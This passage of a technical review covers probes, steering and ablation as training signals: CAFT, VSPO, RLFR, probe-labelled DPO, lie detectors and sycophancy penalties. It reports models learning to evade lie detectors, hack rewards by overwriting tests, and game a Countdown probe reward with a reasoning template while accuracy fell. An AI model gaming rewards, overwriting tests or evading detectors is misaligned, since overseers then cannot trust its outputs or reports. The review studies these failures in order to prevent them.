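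Casademunt and colleagues then tested the models on examples with the cue reversed. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning had usually learned the wrong rule. Removing directions for gender and profession, or for the topic of the irrelevant question, raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. Sparse autoencoder features worked better here than principal components. The method failed on paired grammar questions about subject-verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers could not find separate directions for such similar concepts.

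It is not obvious why ablation works against emergent misalignment, since it appears to do the opposite of preventative steering. A commenter on the CAFT post pointed out that the two methods may sometimes have the same effect. If the average value along a misalignment direction is −4, setting it to zero adds 4 on average, which pushes the model towards misalignment during training.

Casademunt and colleagues replied by testing the ablation's two effects separately. Removing the component from the activations while letting the gradient through worked almost as well as full CAFT on one of the two models and not at all on the other. Removing only the gradient recovered most of the benefit on the second model. It did not work on the first, much as Grant and colleagues found when they removed the gradient along the evil direction.

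They also steered during training with a multiple of the average component that CAFT had removed. This vector had to be reversed for one model but not the other, and scaled to 3 to 5 times its natural size for both. CAFT may therefore act partly as preventative steering on one model and work by blocking gradients on the other. They say they do not know what determines which effect dominates.

The discussion suggests steering when the original model can already produce the trait, as with misalignment, because supplying the trait during training means the weights don't have to learn it. It suggests ablation when the model should not use a concept at all, as with gender in the pronoun task, because no amount of the concept would be right to supply. But ablation works only if the designer finds every direction that carries the concept. Casademunt and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn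 the concept along directions they missed, or learn a different unwanted rule that nobody anticipated.

Ablation removes the concept even where the task needs it. A later paper, *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), tries to remove the misleading correlation while leaving the concept available to the model. Its method finds the direction from the LoRA weight update, without labels, and changes the weight gradients instead of the activations.

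### Steering the answers in reinforcement learning

Steering can also help a model learn a behaviour that it rarely shows. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning method, the model writes several answers to each question, and each answer's score is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. If no answer in a group shows the desired behaviour, comparing the answers cannot favour it, however large the reward for it is.

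Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, address this by having the model write its answers at different steering strengths. (The name stands for vector-steered policy optimization.) To find the vector for a behaviour such as expert-level explanation, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the model's correct answers in an expert style and in an elementary one, and took the mean difference in activations over 200 pairs. The vector stays fixed from then on. Each training step has three parts:

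1. The model answers each question several times, once at each steering strength β, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3.
2. Each answer receives the reward r₀ + αβ, where r₀ is the reward for the task, such as 1 for a correct answer, and α sets how much the behaviour counts.
3. The update changes the probability that the model would write these answers *without* steering.

For example, let α = 1 and suppose the answers at −0.3, −0.15 and 0.15 are correct and those at 0 and 0.3 are wrong. The rewards, from the lowest strength to the highest, are 0.7, 0.85, 0, 1.15 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.6. Training pushes the correct answer at 0.15 up the most and pushes the wrong answer at 0.3 down despite its bonus. If all five answers were correct, β alone would decide the order.

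The bonus depends on the steering strength, not on a probe's reading. The designer fixes the bonus before the model starts writing, so the model can't increase it by shifting its activations or writing text that fools a detector. But nothing checks whether the answer shows the behaviour, so an answer gets the same bonus whether or not the vector works. If the vector also makes answers longer or more confident, training rewards that too.

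The table shows results for Qwen3 4B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on MATH, a set of math problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded how expert the explanations were, from 0 to 100.

| Method | MMLU-Pro, expert level | MMLU-Pro, accuracy | MATH, expert level | MATH, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.3 | 44.0% | 26.5 | 75.1% |
| GRPO with a reward for style | 30.6 | 63.5% | 27.0 | 75.2% |
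| Fine-tuning on Claude's answers | 45.0 | 66.3% | 43.1 | 74.0% |
| The same, then GRPO | 29.1 | 71.6% | 38.1 | 75.2% |
| VSPO | 64.3 | 75.4% | 46.1 | 83.6% |

When the goal was elementary explanations, VSPO lowered the score to 12.4 on MMLU-Pro and 19.9 on MATH, with accuracy of 73.7% and 84.5% respectively. The weak result for GRPO with a style reward fits the argument for VSPO, since a language model judged every answer in that run but the model being trained seldom wrote one in an expert style. Much of the accuracy gain on MMLU-Pro probably comes from reinforcement learning itself, because GRPO after fine-tuning reached nearly the same level, though VSPO has a clear lead on MATH.

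Claude wrote the contrasting pairs and graded the results, which could favour VSPO, but VSPO also scored well above fine-tuning on Claude's answers when Qwen3 4B was used as a second grader (73.6 against 52.9 on MMLU-Pro). The difference in style may still be smaller than the scores suggest, since the paper's sample answers for the two levels both define the terms and then go through all ten options one by one.

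VSPO also helped the model resist misleading suggestions and reason more briefly. When prompts on MMLU-Pro or MATH included a misleading suggestion, VSPO raised the share of correct answers from the original model's 23.6% to 64.2%. For shorter reasoning, VSPO scored 60.8% on MMLU-Pro with an average of 2,345 tokens, while GRPO with a length penalty scored 59.1% with 2,617.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that VSPO can learn faster than GRPO with a behaviour reward, in a simplified setting with a fixed list of possible answers. The proof assumes that positive and negative steering give two sets of answer probabilities, π⁺ and π⁻, whose average is the unsteered model's. For each answer i, define

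ρ(i) = (π⁺(i) − π⁻(i)) / (π⁺(i) + π⁻(i))

This is 1 if only positive steering produces the answer and −1 if only negative steering does. Let i* be the best answer, y(i) the behaviour score of answer i, D_y the gap in average behaviour score between positive and negative steering, D_r the gap in average total reward, and G the number of answers per group. The vector must satisfy two conditions for every other answer i, at every step of training:

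- D_r·(ρ(i*) − ρ(i)) / 2G ≥ γ
- D_y·(ρ(i*) − ρ(i)) ≥ 2(y(i*) − y(i))

The number γ measures how useful the vector is, and VSPO has the better guarantee if γ is large enough. For γ to be large enough, steering must favour the best answer over every alternative, and the behaviour must differ enough between the two steering directions.

Taken literally, the second condition is close to impossible to meet. Suppose behaviour scores run from 0 to 1, the best answer scores 1 and some other answer scores 0. The right side is then 2. Since ρ(i*) − ρ(i) cannot exceed 2 and D_y cannot exceed 1, both must be at their maximum, so positive steering must always produce the full behaviour and negative steering must never produce any. This can't remain true as training succeeds. The unsteered model is the average of the two steered versions, so once it nearly always gives the best answer, both must too, and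 D_y falls towards zero.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover a successful run from start to finish, and the case for VSPO rests on its experiments. The conditions still describe the vector a designer would want, one that makes good answers showing the behaviour more likely relative to all others, including wrong answers that show it equally well. A designer can estimate whether a vector does this before training by steering the original model at each strength and grading the answers for correctness and behaviour.

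## Using a direction as a reward or preference label

A designer can score each answer with a probe and use the score as the reward or to choose which answer to prefer, whereas VSPO rewards the steering strength. Using the score this way changes the model differently from adding a penalty on the probe's output, even with the penalty's sign reversed.

### Two ways to raise a score

Suppose the probe reads the activations of the model in training. The score R then depends on the weights as well as on the answer y, and the average reward is

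J = Σ π(y)·R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Changing the weights changes both factors, so the gradient has two parts:

∇J = E[R·∇log π] + E[∇R]

Here E is the average over the model's own answers. The first term makes high-scoring answers more probable. The second changes the activations so that the same answers score higher. The penalties on p(h) described earlier act only through the second term.

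For example, suppose a model makes a true claim half the time and a false one otherwise, and the probe scores them 0.8 and 0.2. One weight sets the log-odds of making the true claim. Raising it increases the average reward at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.15. Another weight adds a constant to the probe's reading on every answer. The slope of the probe's output is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both claims, so raising this weight increases the average reward at a rate of 0.16. If training followed the full gradient, it would increase the second weight slightly faster, even though that weight doesn't improve accuracy.

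Standard policy-gradient methods, including GRPO, treat the reward as a fixed number and drop the second term, which removes the direct push on the activations. But if the probe reads the student's activations, its scores can still change as a side effect of training. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model prevents this. R then depends only on the text, so ∇R is zero and the same answer always gets the same score.

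A frozen scorer also makes the KL penalty more useful, because the penalty misses changes in activations that leave the text unchanged. When only different text can earn a higher reward, every gain in reward changes the quantity that the penalty measures. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the standard solution to this trade-off:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

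The formula also shows how a model can exploit a frozen scorer. Suppose a confident phrase raises the probe's score by 0.1 without making the answer more accurate. The best policy multiplies the odds of using that phrase by exp(0.1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 0.1 and 148 for β = 0.02. With the scorer frozen, the model has to change its text to raise its score, but the change may not be the one the designer wanted. The next section describes an arithmetic experiment in which a probe reward failed.

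### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues developed RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards) to reduce false claims in Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They used about 20,000 questions that require long factual answers on subjects such as law, medicine and biography.

To get training data for the probes, they had Gemma answer the questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro check the answers on the web. This gave about 5 million claims, roughly 65 per answer, and 23% of the claims were unsupported. They then asked Gemma to maintain, correct or retract each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, but 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

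The researchers trained four probes on these labels:

- The localization probe marks which tokens belong to the same claim.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is false.
- The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction succeeds.
- The retraction probe does the same for a retraction.

The localization probe is a small four-layer transformer, and the other three probes use attention. RLFR therefore tests whether activations can supply a useful reward, but not whether a projection onto one vector can.

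Each round of training has five steps:

1. The student writes answers to a batch of questions.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the answers. The first two probes read its activations and flag claims that they rate at least 70% likely to be false.
3. In a separate context, the student writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. Each response maintains, corrects or retracts the claim.
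4. The frozen copy processes the responses, and the correction or retraction probe scores them.
5. The update compares each response with the average for its claim, as in GRPO.

A correction probe has no reason to detect whether a response is readable or to the point. The reward is therefore a product:

r = legibility × substance × probe score

The frozen Gemma, prompted as a judge, scores each of the first two factors as 0 or 1. The exact rules differ slightly from the product. An unreadable response gets −0.2, and a response that is vague or mentions the correction exercise gets 0. A correction that passes these checks gets between 0.1 and 0.95, but at most 0.65 if it fails a stricter test of specificity. For a retraction, the rules subtract an adjustable amount from the probe's score, then multiply the result by 0.65. This amount grows when more than 40% of responses are retractions.

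These rules exist because retracting a false claim is easier than correcting it. Before training, the student properly retracted 13% of the false claims that the probes caught and fixed 4%. After 60 of the 360 training steps, it retracted 50% and fixed only 3%. By the end, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

Another of the rules had the side effect of teaching the student not to defend true claims. Maintaining a claim earns 0, even when the claim is true and the probes flagged it by mistake. The original Gemma stood by 37% of such claims, but the trained student stood by almost none because of this rule, not because of the probes.

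### What the 58% consists of

On 999 new questions, RLFR reduced false claims by 58%. That figure is for the whole system, not just the trained model. While the student writes, the first two probes check for false claims. Each time they flag one, the student writes 32 responses, the reward probes help pick the best, and the system inserts that response into the answer before the student continues.

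The paper's results give the following averages:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the original removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained student writing normally | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained student with corrections inserted | 9.6 | a further 35% |
| After subtracting the claims that the corrections resolve | 7.4 | a further 13% |

Only the first 10 points come from a change in how the model writes without interruption. The next 35 come from the effect of inserted corrections on later text, either because the model no longer builds on an error or because the corrections make it more careful. Much of this effect doesn't require training. In their summary of the work, Prasad and colleagues report that inserting the original Gemma's corrections already gives a 24.9-point reduction of this kind. The last 13 points are the false claims that the corrections resolve,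 minus the true ones that the student wrongly retracts or "corrects".

With the same probes and inserted corrections, the original Gemma makes 31% fewer false claims overall. The trained student makes about 57% fewer even when it writes only one response per flagged claim. Training on the probe reward therefore adds roughly 25 percentage points to the reduction. Fine-tuning Gemma on the graded corrections and retractions without reinforcement learning reduced false claims by 39% overall in a single run, but it didn't reduce them in uninterrupted answers.

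The student reached its 10% while making about as many checkable claims as the original model, with an average of 63.4 per normal answer against 63.6. Gemini preferred the student's normal answers 50.9% of the time in a blind comparison. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and scores on nine other benchmarks changed by at most one point. In about 3% of the answers with inserted corrections, the student contradicted the question's premise early and then kept interrupting itself. In one of these, it was discussing a real Supreme Court case and wrote that it had never heard of it.

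Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, which weakens the evaluation. If Gemini misjudges some kind of claim, the probes probably learned the same mistake, and the student could exploit it undetected. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 of Gemini's labels by hand, which makes a large error of this sort less likely. They also found that the reward probes picked equally good responses when run on the student's own activations, which is relevant to the later discussion of drift.

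The probes extracted information that prompting Gemma did not elicit well. Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 responses to each flagged claim and compared two ways of picking one. When they used the probes to pick, 34% of the false claims were fixed or properly retracted, compared with 22% when they used Gemma's own 1-to-10 ratings of its responses. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made the model hallucinate more.

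Computing the rewards cost $3,818 over the first 300 steps. Having Gemini grade the same 9.8 million responses would have cost about $344,064 in web searches alone. These figures exclude the cost of the probes' training data. At the same price per search, grading the 660,000 corrections and retractions used for the two reward probes would cost about $23,000, and checking the 5 million original claims would add to that. But a designer pays for this data only once, so the savings grow with the length of training.

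### Labelling preference pairs with a probe

A probe can also label preference data before training begins. The original model generates several answers to each prompt, the probe scores them, and DPO trains the student to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. Because the labels are already fixed, changes in the student's activations during training can't affect them.

Besides the probe penalty, Wehner and Fritz tested using probes to label preferences. In both experiments, they trained a version of Gemma 3 1B without safety training to reply to toxic comments from an online discussion site. A separate text classifier, RoBERTa, labeled replies as toxic or non-toxic. The researchers used these labels to fit linear probes to the average activation over a reply at layer 20, with 500 replies per probe.

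For DPO, the model generated five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The researchers labeled the least toxic reply as chosen and the most toxic as rejected. They scored toxicity with a single probe in one run, the average of ten probes in another, and RoBERTa, applied to the text, in a third. They then tested held-out and refitted probes on the trained models.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of refitted probes |
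|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, labels from RoBERTa | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, labels from 1 probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, labels from 10 probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty from 1 probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty from 10 probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model's replies were toxic 22% to 23% of the time. All three DPO runs lowered this rate, while all three supervised runs raised it because they trained on toxic comments. The penalty had little effect at any strength. In preliminary runs, Wehner and Fritz tried weights from 1 to 1,000 and three ways of combining ten probes, and toxicity never fell below 32%. General language modelling performance, measured on Wikipedia text, was about the same across runs within each half of the study.

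These results come from one training run per method and 100 test comments. A rate of 14% on 100 comments has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the experiment is too small to rank the three DPO methods, and even the fall from 23% to 14% is only suggestive. RoBERTa had an advantage as a labeller because it also graded the final replies.

The researchers had expected training on probes to make toxicity harder to detect, but probes detected it better, as measured by AUC, after DPO with probe labels than after DPO with RoBERTa's. They suggest that a model has to keep the features a probe uses to tell chosen replies from rejected ones. The DPO loss only weakly supports this idea, because the student trains on two texts and a label, never a probe score, whether the labels come from a probe or from RoBERTa. A milder version of the idea is more plausible. A probe's labels follow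 a distinction that the model already represents, so learning them may require less change inside the model.

The difference might also come from the replies being classified rather than from the representations. If RoBERTa's labels removed the most blatant toxic replies, the remaining ones would be closer to the borderline and harder for any probe to classify. The AUC is also noisy with so few toxic replies left.

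Wehner and Fritz conclude that probes are more promising as preference labellers than as penalties. This is consistent with the two gradient terms, since the penalty acts only through the activations and the labels act only through the text. But their experiment doesn't isolate that difference. The supervised runs trained on toxic text and the DPO runs trained on the model's own replies, so the penalty was tested on a much harder task.

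### Lie detectors as labellers

A probe is more useful for labeling lies than for labeling toxicity, which is easy to see in a reply without one. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a set of 65,000 examples in which a model's instructions contain an awkward fact and a user asks about it. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each example has a truthful answer and a deceptive one.

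Cundy and Gleave fitted a linear probe to Llama 3.1 8B on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They simulated labellers who prefer a lie to a truthful answer unless the probe detects the lie. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the probe detected was worth −1, and a lie that it did not detect was worth 2. The larger the difference in value between two answers, the more likely the higher-valued one was to be labelled as preferred. The probe had no further role in training.

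If the probe's misses were random, catching 40% of lies would be enough for the truthful answer to win most comparisons. In the experiments, three conditions favoured honest models:

- Training with DPO. At realistic detection rates, the trained models lied less than 25% of the time. With a probe that caught 82% of lies, one model lied in 15% of its answers. DPO learns from fixed pairs, so the model never tries out new answers to see which ones score well.
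- An accurate probe. With GRPO, where the model does try out new answers, a probe that caught 95% of lies produced a model that lied 8% of the time. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%.
- A strong KL penalty towards an honest reference model. With GRPO and a probe that caught about 70% of lies, the rate of lying fell towards zero as the penalty's weight increased.

Outside these conditions, models could learn to pass the detector without becoming honest. The GRPO runs used a reward model, a language model trained on the labels to score answers, rather than the probe's scores directly. The reward model could therefore learn patterns in the lies the probe missed and reward the student for producing more such lies.

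It is uncertain how far the three conditions carry over to other models. Llama was already fairly honest. The reference model was not independent of the probe, since Cundy and Gleave had fine-tuned it on the chosen answers. They also note that developers of reasoning models now use increasingly weak KL penalties, which would remove one of the three protections.

### Correcting an existing reward

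The experiments so far used a probe to supply the whole training signal, or most of it. A probe can also correct a reward that has a known fault. Reward models that learn from human preferences often favour sycophancy, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, fitted a sycophancy probe to the activations of such a reward model and subtracted its reading S:

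R′ = R − λS

They designed their training data to keep the probe from learning a superficial correlate of sycophancy. In the first data set, the sycophantic answer was always the one that agreed with the user, so a probe trained on it alone would have penalised all agreement. They therefore added questions with known answers, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. The complete training set had about 400 examples. They set λ so that, among answers to the same prompt, the correction varied three quarters as much as the original reward.

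In the sycophancy test, a model comments on a poem three times: with no opinion from the user, after the user says they like the poem, and after the user says they dislike it. The score is how often the comment is more positive than the neutral one when the user likes the poem, minus how often it is when the user dislikes it. A model that ignores the user's opinion scores about 0. Starling-LM, a chat model trained with a reward model, was more positive 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% when the user disliked it, for a score of 63 points.

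Papadatos and Freedman tested the corrected reward without training a model on it. They had a model write up to 32 comments and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing among more comments increased sycophancy with the original reward from a 13-billion-parameter reward model and decreased it with the corrected reward. With a smaller reward model, sycophancy fell even under the original reward, and the correction reduced it further. Picking the best of 32 is mild optimization, because it can move the model's output distribution by a KL divergence of at most about 2.5 and can only select from what the model already writes. These results are therefore weak evidence of what thousands of steps of reinforcement learning would do.

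The same correction can target reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) compares ways to prevent this in Qwen3 4B, including penalising answers that a detector flags. It uses one environment where the model can overwrite the tests that evaluate its code, and another where the model gives medical answers and earns part of its reward for sycophancy. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) adds an environment where the model writes biographies.

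A short calculation shows how accurate the detector must be. Suppose that overwriting the tests always earns 1, that an honest attempt earns 1 with probability q and otherwise 0, and that a flag costs c. If the detector flags a share t of hacks and a share f of honest attempts, honesty pays better when

q > 1 − c(t − f)

With c = 1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2, so hacking still has a higher expected reward on any problem that the model would solve honestly less than a fifth of the time. Doubling the penalty gives an honest attempt the higher expected reward on every problem, but a correct solution that the detector wrongly flags then gets −1, less than an unflagged wrong answer. The calculation also assumes that the detector misses hacks at random. If the model learns which hacks go unflagged, t falls during training.

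### Shaping preferences with directions

Bhalla and colleagues applied the correction r′ = r − λs to preference training, with s as the score for a concept that the model should not learn. DPO has no separate reward to correct, but its loss can include the correction. Under the corrected reward, the best policy satisfies

β·log(π/π₀) = r − λs

up to a constant for each prompt. Solving for r and substituting it into the probability that the chosen answer wins gives the loss

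−log σ( g + λ(s⁺ − s⁻) )

Here g is the difference between the two brackets in the ordinary DPO loss, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the concept scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose people slightly prefer answers with bold text, and the chosen answer scores 2 higher than the rejected one on a direction for bold text. At the start of training, g is 0, and the gradient of the ordinary DPO loss with respect to g has size 0.5. With λ = 1, the size falls to 1 − σ(2) = 0.12, because the bold text already accounts for most of the preference. If the rejected answer scores 2 higher instead, the size rises to 0.88. A negative λ reverses these effects and amplifies the concept.

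Bhalla and colleagues first tested reward shaping on traits they had planted themselves. They rewrote 5% of the training data for Llama 3.1 8B to show a trait such as formality, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. They then computed a mean difference for the trait from separate examples and used it to correct the reward. This substantially reduced all five traits they tried, so a single linear direction can correct a reward, at least when the training data clearly show the trait. Inoculation prompting and steering during training also worked.

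They next used Dolci, a public data set for training chat models, which also teaches models to use more formatting. They tried to reduce one kind of formatting at a time (bold text, emoji, horizontal rules, tables or em dashes) and counted all five by searching the text. Reward shaping and deleting the relevant tokens from the data worked best overall. But a linear probe for one kind of formatting also suppressed the others, as if it had detected formatting in general. Features from a sparse autoencoder had narrower effects but reduced the targeted formatting less, possibly because each feature covered only some uses of it.

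To make models safer, Bhalla and colleagues used the correction to strengthen refusal. Training on Dolci, in which some chosen answers comply with unsafe requests, made models comply with more harmful requests. Rewarding refusal made them refuse more harmful requests while largely preserving their general ability. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusal of harmful requests without also increasing refusal of harmless ones. Filtering the data can stop a model from learning to comply, but the model can't learn more refusal than the remaining data contain. Steering towards refusal on the chosen answers weakened the refusal direction's effect on the trained model. Steering on the rejected answers, so that the vector accounted for the refusals in them, worked better.

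Sycophancy barely changed. The model was already highly sycophantic before preference training, and Dolci contained few sycophantic answers apart from a cluster on physics. Increasing λ brought sycophancy back only to about its level before preference training, because when the chosen and rejected answers are equally sycophantic, s⁺ − s⁻ is zero and the correction in the loss does nothing, whatever the value of λ. Very large values reduced general accuracy and probably just magnified the noise in the scores. A direction for playfulness, in contrast, made the model much more playful and only slightly less accurate.

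This form of reward shaping can therefore change only what the preference pairs distinguish, and it works less well when the unwanted behaviour is tied to other behaviours. Bhalla and colleagues looked for narrow problems in what models learn from Dolci and found four: sycophancy about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question comes from, and inventing links to sensitive resources. The best of their methods reduced each problem on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

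## When training finds a correlate of the concept

A probe can predict a concept almost perfectly and still be a poor training target. Accurate prediction only requires the score to correlate with the concept in existing text. Training tends to raise the score through whatever change to the model is easiest, and the correlation may not hold in the new text the model then produces.

### A probe that reads two features

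Suppose a probe's score is

s = 0.8c + 0.6z

where c is the strength of the concept, such as how well reasoned an answer is, and z is a stylistic correlate, such as how methodical the answer sounds. In existing answers, let both features be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The score's correlation with the concept is then 0.96. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 existing answers raises c by 1.70 standard deviations on average, almost as much as the 1.77 that a perfect judge would achieve.

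Now let c and z stand for changes that training makes to the model's answers. Suppose the changes have effort costs of 2c² and 0.25z², because sounding methodical is easier to learn than reasoning well. Training maximises

0.8c + 0.6z − 2c² − 0.25z²

The best response is c = 0.2 and z = 1.2. The concept adds 0.16 to the score and the style adds 0.72, so 82% of the gain comes from style.

Each feature's contribution is its squared weight divided by twice its penalty coefficient, so a feature with a small penalty coefficient matters even when the probe gives it little weight. If the weight on style were halved to 0.3, style would still account for 53% of the gain.

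In this example the concept improves a little, but it can get worse if the two changes interfere, for instance because a fixed template leaves less room for working out the answer. Adding a penalty of 0.8cz moves the best response to c = −0.06 and z = 1.29, so the score rises by 0.73 while the concept weakens.

### Reward overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this problem in 2023, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then optimised against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the score from the original judge rose, levelled off and fell. When they chose the best of n answers, the true score followed

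R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the score followed a similar curve, d(α − β·log d).

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found that models trained on a flawed reward learn to predict what will earn the reward before they visibly exploit it. A probe for this ability forecast when reward hacking would start and how severe it would become. Ablating the corresponding directions reduced hacking.

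A scorer's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it will work during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* compared real detectors with simulated ones whose only errors were random. In a coding task, simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy prevented hacking at least as well as real detectors that had been equally or more accurate before training. The model can learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern, as it can with z in the example, but not random ones.

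The problem also affects scorers that read text instead of activations. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a separate model rewarded each reasoning step for being faithful to a supplied text. The model being trained began to write steps that were correct but added no information. The researchers then compared each sentence with the most similar earlier one and penalised repetition.

### The Countdown experiment

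The clearest example of a probe reward failing is in a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026). It used Countdown, a game in which the model combines three or four given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, using each number exactly once. A program (the verifier) gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 for anything else. The researchers could therefore check whether a higher probe score meant better answers.

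The experiment started with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model already fine-tuned on worked examples. A hundred steps of reinforcement learning with the verifier as the reward raised its accuracy from 29% to 54% on a small test set. After this training, a logistic probe predicted whether the model's equation would be correct with an AUC of 0.98 on 406 new problems. The probe used the activation at the token that closes the model's reasoning, just before the equation. The same kind of probe at random tokens in the reasoning reached only 0.56.

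The probe worked well for choosing among finished answers. Taking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model answered only if the score exceeded a threshold, it attempted about half the problems and got 98% of those right.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the probe's score the only reward and trained for another 100 steps. The first run started from the model already trained with the verifier. The second started from the earlier fine-tuned model, on which the probe had not been fitted.

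| Step | First run, probe | First run, verifier | Second run, probe | Second run, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In the first run, the probe's score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while verified accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.32. Little went wrong for about 30 steps, so a short trial would not have revealed the problem. In the second run, the probe's score and verified accuracy diverged almost immediately.

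The project's summary gives the first run's drop as 25 points, while its results table gives 31, because they use different measurements. The summary's figure matches the fall in the verifier's score during training. The table's figure is the fall in the accuracy of the first equation in each answer, from 55% to 24%, when the researchers tested the finished model. For the second run, the summary switches to first-equation accuracy, which fell by 22 points, while the verifier's score fell by 13.

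### What the probe rewarded

To find out what had changed in the second run, Yeung and Ramaswamy checked each answer for seven signs of a reasoning template, including "let me", "step by step" and numbered steps. Before the probe became the reward, 15% of the verifier-trained model's answers had at least three of these signs, and the number of signs correlated with correctness at 0.32. After the second run, every answer had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. One answer was supposed to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, but gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

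The researchers conclude that the probe had learned to detect both the template and correctness, and that training then produced only the template. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation. They could have tested the explanation more directly by adding the template to wrong answers and checking whether the probe's score rose. The template was also not the only way to get a high score. The model from the first run learned to write many equations per answer, while the model from the second run usually wrote one.

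The probe's position may also have contributed. A transformer's activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the probe's score was the same whatever equation followed the reasoning. This didn't matter when the probe was used to predict the behaviour of a model that usually wrote down the solution it had found, but when the score became the reward, it did not reinforce writing that solution down.

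The scores may also have risen partly because the model's activations changed. The probe ran on a separate copy of the model, but the researchers replaced that copy with the latest checkpoint every round, so the same text could get a different score later in training. Scoring the final answers with the original model would have shown how much of the increase came from the text.

### Whether the direction became causal

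Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that training turned the probe's direction into one that controls accuracy. Using 97 partly written answers, they added the direction to the activation at the end of the reasoning, let the model continue, and compared the result with that of adding a random direction. They did this first on the original model and then on the model from the first run.

| Steering strength | Original model, probe minus random | Trained model, probe direction | Trained model, random direction | Trained model, difference |
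|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7.2 points | 25.3% | 21.1% | +4.1 points |
| 1 | +2.1 points | 25.3% | 17.0% | +8.3 points |
| 2 | −3.1 points | 17.5% | 22.7% | −5.2 points |

The claim rests on a difference of 8.3 percentage points at a strength of 1. With one continuation for each of 97 answers, that difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is within sampling noise. The percentages are also consistent with two continuations per answer, which would lower the standard error to about 4 points at best. The result would then be borderline, even before correcting for the fact that this difference was chosen as the largest of three.

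Most of the 8.3-point gap also comes from the drop in accuracy when steering along the random direction. The trained model's accuracy was 23.7% without steering. Steering along the probe's direction raised it by 1.6 points, while steering along the random direction lowered it by 6.7. At a strength of 2, the sign reversed.

The researchers note that 8.3 points lies outside the range of −7 to +2 they found on the original model. But that range comes from three measurements, one of which was nearly as large in the opposite direction. They also tested a second direction that predicts correctness, which training had not targeted, and its effects stayed within 1.6 points of the random direction's. That control would be useful in a larger experiment. The study shows that the probe was a bad reward, but not that the direction became causal.

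### Style and length in other probes

In earlier examples, deception directions tracked the wording of replies, and a probe for one kind of formatting suppressed other kinds. Length is another possible correlate.

*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) tested for this correlate directly. The study trained models to stop padding their reasoning once they could give the right answer. To label the padding, the researchers interrupted the model after each step and made it answer. Every step after the first correct answer counted as padding. They fitted a probe to these labels and used it to filter out heavily padded answers during training.

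On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the probe classified 27% of answers from an ordinary training run as padded. The filter reduced this to 8%. A length penalty produced the shortest answers of the three but raised padding to 37%. The filter's advantage also held when Parekh and Goyal compared answers of similar length, so the probe wasn't simply detecting length.

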